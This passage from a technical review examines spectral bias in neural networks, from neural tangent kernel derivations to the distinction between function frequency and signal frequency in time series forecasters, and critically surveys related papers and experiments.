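$$\frac{de_i}{dt}=\nabla_\theta f(x_i)\cdot\frac{d\theta}{dt}=-\sum_j K_{ij}\,e_j,\qquad K_{ij}=\nabla_\theta f(x_i)\cdot\nabla_\theta f(x_j).$$

The matrix $K$ is the neural tangent kernel. Its entry $K_{ij}$ is how much a correction at $x_j$ also moves the output at $x_i$. Two nearby inputs have similar gradients, so a correction at one moves both outputs the same way. The corrections reinforce each other if the errors at the two points have the same sign, but mostly cancel if the errors alternate in sign from point to point, as in a fast oscillation. This is the intuitive reason for spectral bias.

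To get rates, we look for error patterns that shrink without changing shape. These are the eigenvectors of $K$, which satisfy $Kv_m=\lambda_m v_m$. Because $K$ is symmetric, any error is a sum of perpendicular eigenvectors. If $K$ stays constant, each part then decays on its own:

$$e(t)=\sum_m e^{-\lambda_m t}\,\big(v_m\cdot e(0)\big)\,v_m$$

Patterns with larger eigenvalues disappear faster. The fraction of each pattern that remains, $e^{-\lambda_m t}$, does not depend on its initial size. This matches Rahaman and colleagues' finding that amplitude did not change the order. The reversal in the watermarking paper, which also measured relative error, must come from something this theory leaves out.

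A likely candidate is the assumption that $K$ stays constant. The kernel depends on the weights, which change during training. It becomes constant only as the layers grow infinitely wide, because each weight then barely needs to change. Researchers call this the lazy regime. In a network of ordinary width the kernel can change, and Jiang and colleagues describe convergence outside the lazy regime as largely an open question. *Spectral methods* (2026) therefore treats the kernel as an explanation only in certain situations.

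### Frequency 1 against frequency 10

Nothing so far says that the slow patterns are fast oscillations. Basri, Jacobs and colleagues (2019) worked this out for a simple case in *The Convergence Rate of Neural Networks for Learned Functions of Different Frequencies*. Their inputs lie evenly on a circle, and training changes only the first layer of a very wide two-layer ReLU network. The kernel then depends only on the angle $\alpha$ between two inputs:

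$$K(\alpha)=\frac{1}{4\pi}(1+\cos\alpha)(\pi-|\alpha|)$$

Multiplying by such a matrix is a convolution, and by the convolution theorem a convolution only rescales each sine wave. The eigenvectors are therefore sines and cosines, and the eigenvalues are the Fourier coefficients of $K(\alpha)$:

$$\lambda_1=\frac18+\frac{1}{\pi^2},\qquad \lambda_k=\frac{1}{(\pi k)^2}\ \text{ for } k=3,5,7,\dots$$

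$$\lambda_k=\frac{1}{2\pi^2}\left(\frac{1}{(k-1)^2}+\frac{1}{(k+1)^2}\right)\ \text{ for } k=2,4,6,\dots$$

For frequency 1 this gives 0.2263, and for frequency 10 it gives 0.001044. Frequency 10 therefore takes 217 times as long to learn.

| Function frequency | Eigenvalue | Learning time relative to frequency 1 | Error left when frequency 1 is down to 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2263 | 1 | 5% |
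| 2 | 0.0563 | 4 | 47% |
| 5 | 0.00405 | 56 | 95% |
| 10 | 0.00104 | 217 | 98.6% |
| 20 | 0.000255 | 887 | 99.7% |

Learning time grows roughly as $k^2$ at high frequencies, where going from frequency 10 to 20 multiplies it by 4.1. The $k^2$ rule is the usual summary of this result, but it fails for frequency 1 because of the extra 1/8 in $\lambda_1$. It therefore underestimates how much longer frequency 10 takes to learn than frequency 1, predicting a factor of only 100.

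Basri and colleagues tested the prediction by training networks on one sine wave at a time until the error fell to 5%. Training time grew as $k^{1.94}$ both for the two-layer network and for one with five hidden layers, and as $k^{2.11}$ for one with ten hidden layers and skip connections. The theory assumes infinitely wide networks, but it also seems to hold for these finite ones, at least on simple targets. Its predictions are less precise for mixtures of waves. On a sum of waves with frequencies 4 and 14, a network fitted the slower wave after 50 passes through the data and the whole curve only after about 22,000. The ratio of these times is about 440, while the formula gives about 15. The comparison is rough, because there is no exact definition of when the network has fitted either one.

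Even in this theory, networks do not always learn lower frequencies first. Without bias terms, the eigenvalues for odd frequencies from 3 up are zero, so the network can learn frequency 4 but never frequency 3.

### Uneven inputs

Real data do not lie evenly on a circle. In *Frequency Bias in Neural Networks for Input of Non-Uniform Density*, Basri, Galun and colleagues (2020) let the density of the inputs, $p(x)$, vary from one region to another. The eigenvectors are still waves, but they oscillate faster where data are dense, with a local frequency proportional to $\sqrt{p}$. If one region has four times as many examples per unit of length as another, the same eigenvector oscillates twice as fast there. The time to learn a wave of frequency $k$ near a point $x$ grows as

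$$\frac{k^2}{p(x)}.$$

A network can learn a high frequency where data are dense before it learns a low one where data are sparse. In one example, the network needed 40 passes through the data to fit the slow wave in the sparse region, and by then it had fitted most of the fast wave in the dense region. This makes it harder to avoid fitting noise by stopping training early, because the network may fit the noise in the dense region before it has learned the signal in the sparse one.

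The proof covers two-layer networks on a circle. For inputs on a sphere in $d$-dimensional space, experiments suggest that training time scales as $k^d/p$, so doubling the frequency multiplies it by about 8 in three dimensions and about 1,000 in ten. Deep fully connected networks behave similarly, although they seem to learn the lower frequencies faster than shallow ones do.

### The choice of activation function

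The $k^2$ in these rates comes from the shape of the ReLU. When training changes the first layer, the gradient involves the slope of the ReLU, a step function whose Fourier coefficients fall as $1/k$. The kernel multiplies two gradients, so its eigenvalues fall as $1/k^2$. If training changes only the output weights, the gradient is the ReLU itself. Its coefficients fall as $1/k^2$, so the eigenvalues fall as $1/k^4$.

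Hong, Siegel and colleagues (2022) analyse this second case in *On the Activation Function Dependence of the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks*. They place $n$ ReLU units at equal intervals along a line and prove that the ratio between the largest and smallest eigenvalues grows as $n^4$, which is on the order of 100 million for 100 units. They then replace the ReLU with a "Hat" function, which rises from 0 to 1, falls back to 0 and stays there. If the width of the hats is matched to the spacing, the ratio stays bounded however many units there are. Each hat overlaps only its neighbours, so a correction at one point barely affects the rest of the curve, and quickly and slowly varying errors shrink at similar rates.

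In the first experiment, networks with 8,000 hidden units fitted $\sin x+\sin 3x+\sin 5x$. The ReLU and tanh networks learned the low frequencies first, while the Hat network showed no such order. However, the Hat network's initial weights also had a larger standard deviation, 0.8 against 0.1 for the other two. In the analysis of tanh units, larger weights alone weaken the bias, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the activation from that of the initial weights. The proof for fixed, evenly spaced units is better evidence that activation matters.

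*Neural Spectral Bias and Conformal Correlators I* (2026) reports that the bias is weaker with ReLU than with smooth activations, because ReLU allows kinks. This is consistent with the decay rates, since a power of $k$ (ReLU) falls more slowly than an exponential (smooth activations). Changing the activation may not help with time series, however. Sun and colleagues found that it helped a two-layer network on sine waves but gave poor results in forecasting models.

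### The choice of optimiser

The exponential decay above assumes plain gradient descent. Other optimisers rescale the gradient before each step. The Levenberg–Marquardt method, which Jiang and colleagues study, multiplies it by $(\mu I+J^{\top}J)^{-1}$, where $J$ contains the gradients $\nabla_\theta f(x_i)$ as rows and $\mu$ is a chosen constant. The decay rate of each eigenvector changes from $\lambda$ to

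$$\frac{\lambda}{\mu+\lambda}.$$

On the circle with $\mu=\lambda_{10}$, the rate is 0.995 for frequency 1 and 0.5 for frequency 10, which reduces the ratio between them from 217 to about 2. As $\mu$ approaches zero, the method becomes Gauss–Newton and all rates become equal, except for patterns with eigenvalues below a numerical cutoff, which the network doesn't learn at all.

Jiang and colleagues confirmed this on a small network with 80 hidden units, where Gauss–Newton reduced the error at the first ten frequencies almost uniformly. The advantage ended when training left the lazy regime. The method also generalised worse on other tasks. A transformer learning modular addition reached 45% accuracy on unseen examples with a Gauss–Newton method and 100% with Adam, the most common optimiser in deep learning. On handwritten digits, Levenberg–Marquardt also lost accuracy, but switching to a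 variant of Adam after 2,000 steps recovered it.

Adam also rescales each parameter's gradient, but this does not remove the bias. Rahaman and colleagues used Adam in their sine-wave experiments, and *Blockwise Stabilized Adaptive Cubic Regularization with Subsolvers via Recurrence* (2026) lists Adam among the optimisers under which high frequencies lag by orders of magnitude. How much a stronger optimiser helps also depends on the architecture. In *RepNN* (2026), SOAP, an optimiser that approximates second derivatives, cut the test error of one network for physics problems from 0.0149 to 0.0015, but that of another, a Fourier neural operator, only from 0.0277 to 0.0247. These errors cover all frequencies together, so they are indirect evidence about spectral bias.

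### Apparent reversals and apparent bias

Zhai (2025) argues in *Is the Frequency Principle always valid?* that high frequencies can converge first when the initial error has a suitable shape. The paper compares how fast the errors fall in absolute terms. In the kernel formula that speed is $\lambda_m$ times the remaining error, so on the circle a frequency-10 error more than 217 times as large as the frequency-1 error does fall faster. A larger fraction of it remains at any later time, however, so this isn't a reversal in Rahaman and colleagues' sense. The paper's formula for the frequency content of a ReLU unit on a sphere is also wrong. It gives a positive value at frequency 3, where the integral it is meant to evaluate is

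$$\int_0^1 t\,\frac{5t^3-3t}{2}\,dt=0.$$

A more serious challenge is that an eigenvector can mix many frequencies. In *The Dynamics of Spectral Bias in Operator Learning*, Ainslie, Lai and Chattopadhyay (2026) train networks to map one vector to another, such as the load along a stretched string to the string's shape. They use "spectral bias" to refer to the frequencies within these vectors, which correspond to the frequencies in a signal. Linear models learn these frequencies in an order set by the variance of the training inputs at each one. In fully connected nonlinear networks, each slowly learned eigenvector mixes many frequencies, and the error left after training is about the same at all of them.

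Relative error would still show spectral bias for these networks, because the true solutions have little power at high frequencies. Relative error alone can't show whether a network learns a frequency slowly or the frequency is weak in the data. Ainslie and colleagues computed the kernel from the last steps of training and included Adam's rescaling, so their analysis does not require infinite width or a constant kernel.

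### Fourier feature inputs

The standard remedy for spectral bias comes from computer graphics, where a network may store an image by mapping the coordinates of each pixel to its colour. Ordinary networks produce blurred images in this role. In *Fourier Features Let Networks Learn High Frequency Functions in Low Dimensional Domains*, Tancik, Srinivasan and colleagues (2020) replace the coordinates $v$ with a list of sines and cosines before the first layer:

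$$\gamma(v)=\big[a_1\cos(2\pi b_1\cdot v),\ a_1\sin(2\pi b_1\cdot v),\ \dots,\ a_m\cos(2\pi b_m\cdot v),\ a_m\sin(2\pi b_m\cdot v)\big]$$

The simplest case has one coordinate and one frequency, $b=10$. As $v$ goes from 0 to 1, the point $(\cos 20\pi v,\sin 20\pi v)$ goes around a circle ten times. The wave $\sin 20\pi v$ has frequency 10 in $v$, but it is the second coordinate of this point and has frequency 1 on the circle, so the 217-fold delay disappears. However, with a single frequency, any two values of $v$ a tenth apart produce the same input, and the network must give them the same output. The mapping therefore needs a range of frequencies.

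The mapping makes $K$ depend only on the difference between two coordinates, and the choice of $a_j$ and $b_j$ determines how quickly its eigenvalues fall. Tancik and colleagues tested this on one-dimensional noise signals with 32 training points, using $b_j=j$ and $a_j=1/j^p$. Smaller values of $p$ give more weight to high frequencies. Training error fell steadily as $p$ decreased, but the error between training points was lowest at $p=1$ and rose at smaller values because the network started overfitting. When the frequencies were chosen at random, their typical size mattered much more than their exact distribution.

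Fourier features encode the position at which the network should return a value, such as a pixel's location or the time of day, whereas a Fourier transform of a time series rewrites the measured values. Tancik and colleagues note that earlier time series models used similar mappings to encode time, but the kernel argument gives no reason to expect that transforming a lookback window would have the same effect.

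Later work mostly tries to choose better frequencies. Feng, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Spectral Bias via Cross-Attention*, start with random frequencies at several scales, learn an amplitude for each, and let the network emphasise different scales for different inputs. They can also take the DFT of a partly trained solution and add its strongest frequencies. *Operator-informed initialization for Fourier features physics-informed neural networks* (2026) instead chooses the starting frequencies to suit the differential equation the network has to solve. Other methods change the training loss or the activation functions rather than the inputs. Yu and colleagues list losses that also penalise errors in a function's derivatives, which gives fast oscillations more weight. Kolmogorov–Arnold networks, which learn their activation functions, also have flatter kernel spectra, but *A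 Practitioner's Guide to Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2025) warns that this can make training less stable.

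## Whether the argument carries over from functions to signals

Most forecasters never receive the time as an input. They receive past values, and this changes which functions they have to learn. Take a sine wave sampled at regular steps, $x(t)=A\cos(\omega t+\varphi)$, where $\omega$ is the angle it turns through in one step. The addition formula for cosines gives

$$x(t+1)=2\cos(\omega)\,x(t)-x(t-1).$$

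This holds for every amplitude, phase and $\omega$. A model that receives the last two values can therefore forecast a sine wave of any signal frequency exactly, by multiplying the latest value by a constant and subtracting the one before it. The daily wave in the household series has four samples per cycle, so $\cos\omega=0$ and the forecast is the value from twelve hours earlier with its sign flipped.

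The forecasting function is linear, so it doesn't oscillate over the space of inputs, however fast the signal oscillates in time. Its steepness is $\sqrt{1+4\cos^2\omega}$, which is about 2.24 for the slowest and fastest waves and 1 for a wave with four samples per cycle, so the steepness doesn't grow steadily with signal frequency. For a sum of $m$ sine waves, the next value is a linear function of the last $2m$ values, so a lookback window of 96 values is enough for 48 waves. Spectral bias concerns function frequency, so it gives no reason to expect a network to learn the fast waves last.

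The converse case is a slow signal with a fast function. Suppose every series in a dataset is a single slow cycle, differing only in amplitude, which lies between 0 and 1. The label is 1 if the second decimal of the amplitude is odd and 0 if it is even, so a series of amplitude 0.734 has label 1 and one of amplitude 0.744 has label 0. The signals contain only the lowest signal frequency, but the label goes through 50 full cycles as the amplitude rises from 0 to 1, so a network would be slow to learn it.

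Chaotic series provide a less contrived example. The rule $x(t+1)=4x(t)(1-x(t))$ produces a series that looks like noise and has a flat power spectrum. As a function of the current value, the forecast one step ahead is a parabola with one hump. The forecast ten steps ahead has 512 humps. The two tasks use the same signal and differ only in function frequency.

Both kinds of frequency appear in the formula for a wave over the input space, $\cos(\mathbf k\cdot x)$, where $x$ is the lookback window and $\mathbf k$ has one entry per time step. The length $\|\mathbf k\|$ is the function frequency, which is the frequency that spectral bias concerns. If the entries of $\mathbf k$ themselves rise and fall like a wave across the window, the direction of $\mathbf k$ determines a signal frequency.

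Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2019) warn against this confusion in *Frequency Principle*. They use "frequency" to mean "response frequency", another name for function frequency, not "image (or input) frequency". They isolate the low-frequency part of the labels by averaging each image's label with those of similar images, leaving the images themselves unchanged. On handwritten digits and small photographs, the networks fitted this averaged part of the labels faster than the remainder.

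*Exploring The Effect of High-frequency Components in GANs Training* (2021), a paper on image generators, distinguishes the same two categories and cites separate studies as evidence that networks learn low frequencies first in each. Networks may well learn low signal frequencies first, but that claim needs its own evidence and explanation.

### Networks that take time as their input

The two meanings of frequency are the same when the network's only input is time. Such a network stores a recording by mapping each moment to the value measured then, so the function it learns is the signal and has the same frequencies. Spectral bias therefore applies directly, for instance when someone uses the network to compress a recording or fill gaps in it.

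Papers that apply spectral bias to time series often start from this case. In the first test by Sun and colleagues, the two-layer network receives only $x$, yet they treat their later tests on lookback windows as addressing the same question. The sine-wave tests in the watermarking paper by Zhou and colleagues appear to have the same design.

The work by Rahaman and colleagues on inputs that lie along a curve offers a partial bridge to lookback windows. Besides the experiments with petals, they derive a condition that links frequencies along the curve to frequencies in the surrounding space. Let $\gamma(z)$ be the input at position $z$ on the curve and $J(z)$ its derivative, which describes how fast the input moves as $z$ increases. A wave over the input space with frequency $\mathbf k$ mainly produces those frequencies $l$ along the curve for which, at some $z$,

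$$l=J(z)\,\mathbf k.$$

For a forecaster, $z$ is time and $\gamma(z)$ is the lookback window. As a sine wave runs on, its window travels round a closed loop in input space, once per cycle. If the window has $L$ values and holds a whole number of cycles, it moves at speed $A\omega\sqrt{L/2}$. The value to be forecast oscillates at $l=\omega$. The lowest function frequency that meets the condition is then

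$$|\mathbf k|=\frac{\omega}{A\omega\sqrt{L/2}}=\frac1A\sqrt{\frac2L}.$$

A faster wave makes the target change faster and moves the window through input space faster by the same factor, so the signal's frequency does not affect how quickly the function must vary across input space. A weaker wave does require faster variation, because it traces a smaller loop on which the function must still complete a cycle.

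The link between functions and signals is only partial because it covers one clean wave at a time. Noise moves the windows off the loop, and the condition describes which functions would fit, but not how long gradient descent takes to find them. Still, it suggests looking for a bias in forecasters that depends on the amplitude of each wave in the input rather than its frequency.

### The bias that forecasters do have

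A linear forecaster is simple enough to work out completely. Let $x$ be the lookback window with its mean removed, $y$ the next value and $w\cdot x$ the forecast. The loss is half the average squared error, $\tfrac12\mathbb E(w\cdot x-y)^2$. Its gradient is $C(w-w^*)$, where $w^*$ are the best possible weights and

$$C=\mathbb E[xx^{\top}]$$

is the window's autocovariance matrix. Each entry of $C$ is the covariance between two positions in the window. It is also the loss's matrix of second derivatives, or curvature. Gradient descent with very small steps therefore gives

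$$\frac{d(w-w^*)}{dt}=-C\,(w-w^*),$$

and along an eigenvector of $C$ with eigenvalue $\lambda_m$ the error in the weights shrinks as $e^{-\lambda_m t}$.

This is the same decay law as for the tangent kernel, except that the eigenvectors are patterns across the time steps of a window rather than across training examples. That difference makes it possible to draw conclusions about signal frequency. *Eigenspace Restructuring* (2021) also uses linear regression as a warm-up for the theory of nonlinear networks.

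It remains to find the eigenvectors. If the series is stationary, meaning that its statistics don't change over time, the covariance between two values depends only on the number of steps between them. Multiplying by $C$ is then a convolution, except near the edges of the window, so the eigenvectors are nearly Fourier waves, as they were for the kernel on the circle. The eigenvalue of the $k$-th wave is nearly the variance of the data along it:

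$$\lambda_k\approx\frac1L\sum_{m,n}C_{mn}\cos\frac{2\pi k(m-n)}{L}.$$

This is the power spectrum, up to a constant factor. *An Analytical Theory of Spectral Bias in the Learning Dynamics* (2025), a paper on image generators, gives the same identity: in the Fourier basis, the diagonal of the covariance matrix is the power spectrum.

A linear forecaster learns how to respond to strong frequencies first. Doubling the amplitude of a wave quadruples its power, and the forecaster learns it four times as fast. Ainslie and colleagues find the same order in their linear models and conclude that in this case "spectral bias is exactly the data spectrum". The bias is toward high-power frequencies, whether those are low or high. The name still fits in one sense, because Yu and colleagues trace the word "spectral" to the eigenvalues of the tangent kernel, and the powers of the frequencies are eigenvalues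 too.

### A worked case

Many real series drift, so that each value stays close to the one before. A standard model of this is

$$x(t)=0.9\,x(t-1)+\text{noise},$$

where the noise is independent from step to step. If the noise has variance 1, the power at angular frequency $\omega$ is

$$S(\omega)=\frac{1}{1.81-1.8\cos\omega}.$$

This is $1/0.1^2=100$ at the lowest frequency and $1/1.9^2=0.277$ at the highest, where the wave alternates from sample to sample. The ratio is 361.

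| Samples per cycle | Power | Learning time relative to the lowest frequency | Error left when the lowest frequency is down to 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| no cycle ($\omega=0$) | 100 | 1 | 5% |
| 96 | 72 | 1.4 | 12% |
| 24 | 14 | 7.1 | 66% |
| 8 | 1.9 | 54 | 95% |
| 4 | 0.55 | 181 | 98% |
| 2 | 0.28 | 361 | 99% |

"Error" here means the error in the forecaster's response to a given frequency. With hourly data, the forecaster would take seven times as long to learn its response to a daily cycle as to the slowest drift.

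The figures are for very long windows. With a window of two values, the eigenvectors are their sum and difference, and the eigenvalues differ by a factor of 19. With 96 values, the largest eigenvalue is 338 times the smallest.

The best forecast in this example is 0.9 times the latest value, so the ideal weights are a single spike on the last sample. A spike contains all frequencies equally. Because the network learns the low frequencies first, its weights early in training are spread over many recent samples and the forecast resembles a moving average, with the spike sharpening later.

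Training may well stop before the forecaster learns to respond to short cycles. Cycles shorter than eight samples take up three quarters of the frequency range but hold only 8% of the variance. A forecaster that never learned to respond to them would still have removed 92% of the error that training can remove, so someone watching only the total loss might conclude that it had finished learning.

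Changing the sign of the coefficient reverses the order in which the forecaster learns the frequencies. In the series $x(t)=-0.9\,x(t-1)+\text{noise}$, the fastest frequency has 361 times the power of the slowest, and the same forecaster, trained in the same way, learns the fastest first. A network with an inherent bias toward slow signals would not learn them in this order.

### Why amplitude matters here

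Rahaman and colleagues found that amplitude did not change the order in which their network learned its sine waves. Sun and colleagues report that a two-layer network also learned low frequencies first, even when the fastest of three waves had three times the amplitude of the slowest. In the linear forecaster, however, amplitude decides the order. The network and forecaster results can both be right, because amplitude enters the two problems at different places.

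Rahaman and colleagues' network receives only a position $z$, so making one wave larger changes the target but not the inputs. The kernel depends only on the inputs and the weights, so at a given point in training the rates stay the same. A forecaster's inputs are values of the signal, so making one wave larger also changes the lookback window, which changes $C$ and therefore the rate.

Rahaman and colleagues found that networks learned low frequencies first even when the low-frequency components were the smallest. *Binned Spectral Power Loss for Improved Prediction of Chaotic Systems* attributes this order to the large components of the signal, which dominate the error early in training, but that can't explain the cases where the low-frequency components were the smallest. *Amplifier* (2025) makes a similar argument without appealing to low frequencies. It divides a series into high-energy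 and low-energy components and points out that a forecaster neglects the low-energy ones because the high-energy ones account for most of the loss at the start of training.

When a component makes up a large share of the loss, its error falls faster in absolute terms, but not necessarily in relative terms. In forecasting, it is hard to tell whether the relative speed depends on the share of the loss or on the autocovariance of the lookback window, because a wave that is strong in the target is usually strong in the window too. An experiment could separate the two explanations by amplifying one frequency in the target only. If the share of the loss matters, the forecaster should learn that frequency faster in relative terms. If the autocovariance matters, the relative speed should stay the same, at least for a linear forecaster trained with plain gradient descent.

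The description suggests that the network in the watermarking paper by Zhou and colleagues took time as its input. If so, the amplitudes appeared only in the target, so the autocovariance can't explain the reversal.

### Reversing the amplitudes in a Transformer

The derivation covers a linear model, but most forecasting models aren't linear. In *Fredformer*, Piao, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested a Transformer. They generated two synthetic series of 10,000 steps, each containing the same three frequencies. Amplitude fell with frequency in one series and rose with it in the other. They tracked the relative error at each frequency over 50 passes through the data.

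When the lowest frequency was the strongest, the Transformer reduced its relative error there to about 0.01, while the error at the highest frequency was still almost 0.95. When the highest frequency was the strongest, the order reversed, and the highest frequency had the smallest error. Both series contained the same frequencies, so frequency can't explain the order. This is the clearest evidence that a nonlinear forecaster has the bias predicted from the autocovariance.

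The paper's set-up paragraph matches the two amplitude orders to the left and right panels of the figure, but its results paragraph reverses them. If the set-up paragraph were right, the Transformer would have learned the weakest wave best both times. That would contradict the paper's definition of the bias, in which a larger share of the amplitude goes with a smaller relative error. The version in the results paragraph is almost certainly the intended one. Still, the finding rests on two synthetic series, and someone should repeat the experiment.

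A follow-up experiment suggests that power is only part of the explanation. Piao and colleagues rescaled a series with four strong frequencies so that all four had the same amplitude in the input. The forecasts improved at the three frequencies the Transformer had neglected, but the relative errors there stayed high. A linear forecaster would have learned all four frequencies at the same speed once their power was equal. The errors fell much further when the Transformer received Fourier coefficients instead of time steps, so the form of the input also matters.

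### Evidence from image networks

Researchers have tested the role of input power more thoroughly on images, where "signal frequency" means the fineness of detail. Godfrey and colleagues trained convolutional networks on ordinary photographs and on the same photographs after a filter removed the coarse structure. Ordinary photographs have most of their power at low spatial frequencies, and the networks trained on them were most sensitive to those frequencies. In networks trained on the filtered photographs, sensitivity shifted toward the frequencies that remained. In one family of networks, the curve of sensitivity against frequency became U-shaped, with its lowest point near the filter's cutoff.

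Their theory concerns the end of training rather than its speed. It assumes a linear model with weight decay, a penalty on large weights. If $\tau_k$ is the data's variance at frequency $k$ and $\lambda$ the strength of the penalty, the trained model's response at that frequency is

$$\frac{\tau_k}{\lambda+\tau_k}$$

times what it would have been without the penalty. With the drifting series from the worked case and $\lambda=1$, the forecaster would keep 99% of its response at the lowest frequency and 22% at the highest. Longer training would not restore the rest. Weight decay therefore turns a delay into a permanent bias.

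The theory also predicts that sensitivity should follow the data's spectrum more closely in deeper networks and under stronger weight decay. In a family of networks built to resemble the theory, with filters as large as the image, both predictions held. Some results did not fit:

- Networks trained on filtered photographs were still sensitive to the lowest frequencies, where their training data had no power at all. In many cases they were more sensitive there than untrained networks, so this was not a leftover from the random starting weights. Godfrey and colleagues suspect the nonlinear functions, the small filters and pooling, which merges neighbouring values.
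- The predictions could fail in networks with residual connections, which carry a layer's input past it unchanged.
- Networks trained with a contrastive loss, which pulls the representations of matching images together, had quite different sensitivities.

Residual connections are standard in Transformers and in many time series classifiers, so the second exception matters here.

Hacohen and Weinshall (2021), in *Principal Components Bias in Over-parameterized Linear Models*, study the order of learning itself. Principal components are the eigenvectors of the data's covariance matrix, arranged from the largest variance to the smallest. For a deep linear network of $D$ layers, with wide hidden layers and small steps of size $\mu$, they prove that early in training the weights along component $j$ follow

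$$w_j(t)\approx(1-\mu D d_j)^t\,w_j(0)+\big[1-(1-\mu D d_j)^t\big]\,w_j^*,$$

where $d_j$ measures the data's variance along that component. Depth speeds up all components by the same factor and leaves their order alone. They confirmed the effect in five-layer linear networks trained on pictures of cats and dogs. When they whitened the pictures, which means rescaling the components to equal variance, the order disappeared.

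In nonlinear networks the effect is strongest at the start of training. Hacohen and Weinshall trained convolutional networks on full images and tested them on images reduced to their strongest components. Accuracy peaked after a few passes through the data and then fell when the test images kept 1 or 10 components, but it kept rising when they kept 100 or 1,000. The networks apparently relied on the strongest components first and used others later.

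Whitening affected nonlinear networks less than linear ones. Separately trained networks tend to learn the same images early and the same images late. Whitening largely destroyed this agreement for linear networks. For a 19-layer convolutional network, it reduced the agreement only moderately overall, but halved it among the fifth of the images learned fastest.

Hacohen and Weinshall also changed the labels to depend on only the first 10, 50 or 500 components. A nonlinear network learned faster when the labels depended on fewer components, even when the labels were unrelated to the content of the pictures. This comes close to a causal test, although a rule that uses 10 components is also simpler than one that uses 500.

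They argue that this bias and spectral bias are "inherently different", because the covariance matrix doesn't depend on the labels and the function frequency of the target does. They also tried to use spectral bias to predict the order in which networks learn images. For each image, they measured the share of its nearest neighbours that have the same label, since a function has to vary rapidly to classify an image surrounded by other classes. When they compared images by raw pixels, this share correlated only weakly with how early the networks learned an image (0.46 on a set of small mammals), and not at all on a larger dataset. When they used the activations of the second-to-last layer instead, the correlation on the small mammals was 0.85. Spectral bias may therefore be a better description of how a network uses a representation it has already learned than of how it learns that representation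 from raw data.

The principal components of photographs, like those of stationary series, are close to Fourier waves, because the statistics are roughly the same everywhere in the picture. Recordings that always start at the same event, such as a heartbeat, are not stationary. Their principal components may look like typical heartbeats rather than sine waves. If so, a network that learns the strongest components first isn't learning frequencies in any useful sense.

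### When correlated inputs bring the bias back

*Autocorrelation Reintroduces Spectral Bias in KANs for Time Series Forecasting* (Zeng, Wang and Wang, 2026) comes closest to combining the two kinds of frequency. Kolmogorov–Arnold networks (KANs) apply a learned curve to each input separately and add up the results. Earlier theory predicted little spectral bias in KANs, but it assumed statistically independent inputs, and the values in a lookback window are far from independent.

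The relevant quantity is the condition number $\kappa$, the ratio between the largest and smallest curvature of the loss, leaving out directions in which the parameters are redundant. A large $\kappa$ means that some patterns take much longer to learn than others. For a one-layer KAN with $p$ past values as inputs, Zeng and colleagues derive

$$\frac{\lambda_{\max}(R)}{2\lambda_{\min}(R)}\le\kappa\le\frac{p\,c}{\lambda_{\min}(R)}.$$

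Here $R$ is the autocorrelation matrix of the window (the autocovariance divided by the variance), and $c$ depends only on the type of curve. With independent inputs, the upper limit is $pc$. For the drifting series with 96 past values, even the lower limit is 169. The derivation assumes that the learned curves have the same correlations as the raw values, which is only approximately true.

They tested this on synthetic series whose autocorrelation they could adjust from 0.1 to 0.8. The target combined two summaries of the window. One, $V_{\text{easy}}$, adds up neighbouring values, and so picks out slow movement. The other, $V_{\text{hard}}$, weights each group of three values by 1, −2 and 1, and so picks out fast movement. After scaling both to unit variance, they set

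$$y=\sin(V_{\text{easy}})+\sin(3V_{\text{hard}})+\sin(6V_{\text{hard}})+\text{noise}.$$

The KAN learned the first term well throughout. Its errors on the other two grew rapidly with autocorrelation, and with 15 past values it barely learned them. Zeng and colleagues then applied a discrete cosine transform to the window and rescaled the coefficients to have equal variance. With this input the KAN learned all three terms, and its error hardly depended on the autocorrelation.

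The design doesn't separate signal frequency from function frequency, because the easy term has a slow pattern and a slowly varying sine, while the two hard terms have a fast pattern and rapidly varying sines. A full test would also include $\sin(6V_{\text{easy}})$ and $\sin(V_{\text{hard}})$.

When neighbouring values are strongly correlated, $V_{\text{hard}}$ is small before scaling, so scaling it to unit variance magnifies it. With three past values, its variance before scaling is $6-8\rho+2\rho^2$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between neighbours. This falls from 5.22 at $\rho=0.1$ to 0.88 at $\rho=0.8$, so the hard terms vary 2.4 times as fast over the inputs the network receives, while the easy term varies about a third more slowly. The growing errors could therefore be ordinary spectral bias, acting on a target whose function frequency rises with the autocorrelation. The condition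 for curves suggested the same effect, since the function must vary rapidly if the target depends strongly on a weak wave.

The success of the cosine transform is also hard to interpret, for two reasons. First, the transform itself only rotates the inputs, which leaves the eigenvalues of their covariance matrix unchanged, so in a linear forecaster only the rescaling afterwards would equalise the learning speeds. Second, the patterns for $V_{\text{easy}}$ and $V_{\text{hard}}$ are exact cosine waves for every window length in the experiment, so each becomes a single input after the transform and the rescaling. The target is then a sum of curves in single inputs, which is the form that KANs represent most easily. The improvement may be due as much to this coincidence as to the removal of correlations. A target built from patterns that are not cosine waves would be a fairer test.

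### A survey of forecasters

Sun and colleagues provide the broadest evidence from real data. They trained ten forecasters on ETTh2, a standard dataset of hourly readings from an electricity transformer, and split the forecast errors into three bands: the lowest 10% of the frequencies, the next 40% and the top half. The table shows six of the ten forecasters. The first four numeric columns give what Sun and colleagues call the root mean squared error (RMSE) at those frequencies, and the last gives the ordinary mean squared error over time steps.

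| Forecaster | Low | Middle | High | All frequencies | Error over time steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DLinear | 0.56 | 0.63 | 1.77 | 1.06 | 0.343 |
| FITS | 0.15 | 0.72 | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.272 |
| Autoformer | 0.26 | 0.67 | 1.60 | 0.88 | 0.397 |
| FEDformer | 0.47 | 1.39 | 1.45 | 0.84 | 0.347 |
| TimesNet | 0.40 | 0.67 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.320 |
| FreTS | 0.80 | 0.23 | 1.51 | 0.93 | 0.351 |

In eight of the ten forecasters, including the four not in the table, the error rises from the low band to the middle band and again from the middle to the high. The two exceptions are TimesNet and FreTS. Sun and colleagues name only TimesNet, but the error of FreTS in the low band is more than three times its error in the middle band.

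The most informative entries are DLinear and FITS, which are linear and have no activation functions. They can't represent rapidly varying functions, so spectral bias in Rahaman and colleagues' sense, which is learning such functions late, can't produce the pattern. Sun and colleagues draw part of this conclusion, writing that activation functions can't be solely responsible. The data's power spectrum could produce the pattern, since most of the power in such data usually lies at low frequencies. For FITS, a simpler possible cause is its optional low-pass filter, which removes high frequencies by design.

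Sun and colleagues believe TimesNet is an exception because its two-dimensional Fourier transform makes it overfit the high frequencies, but they report no test of this. TimesNet's error in the high band is 18 times smaller than the next best forecaster's, a gap so large that a misprint or a difference in scaling is worth ruling out.

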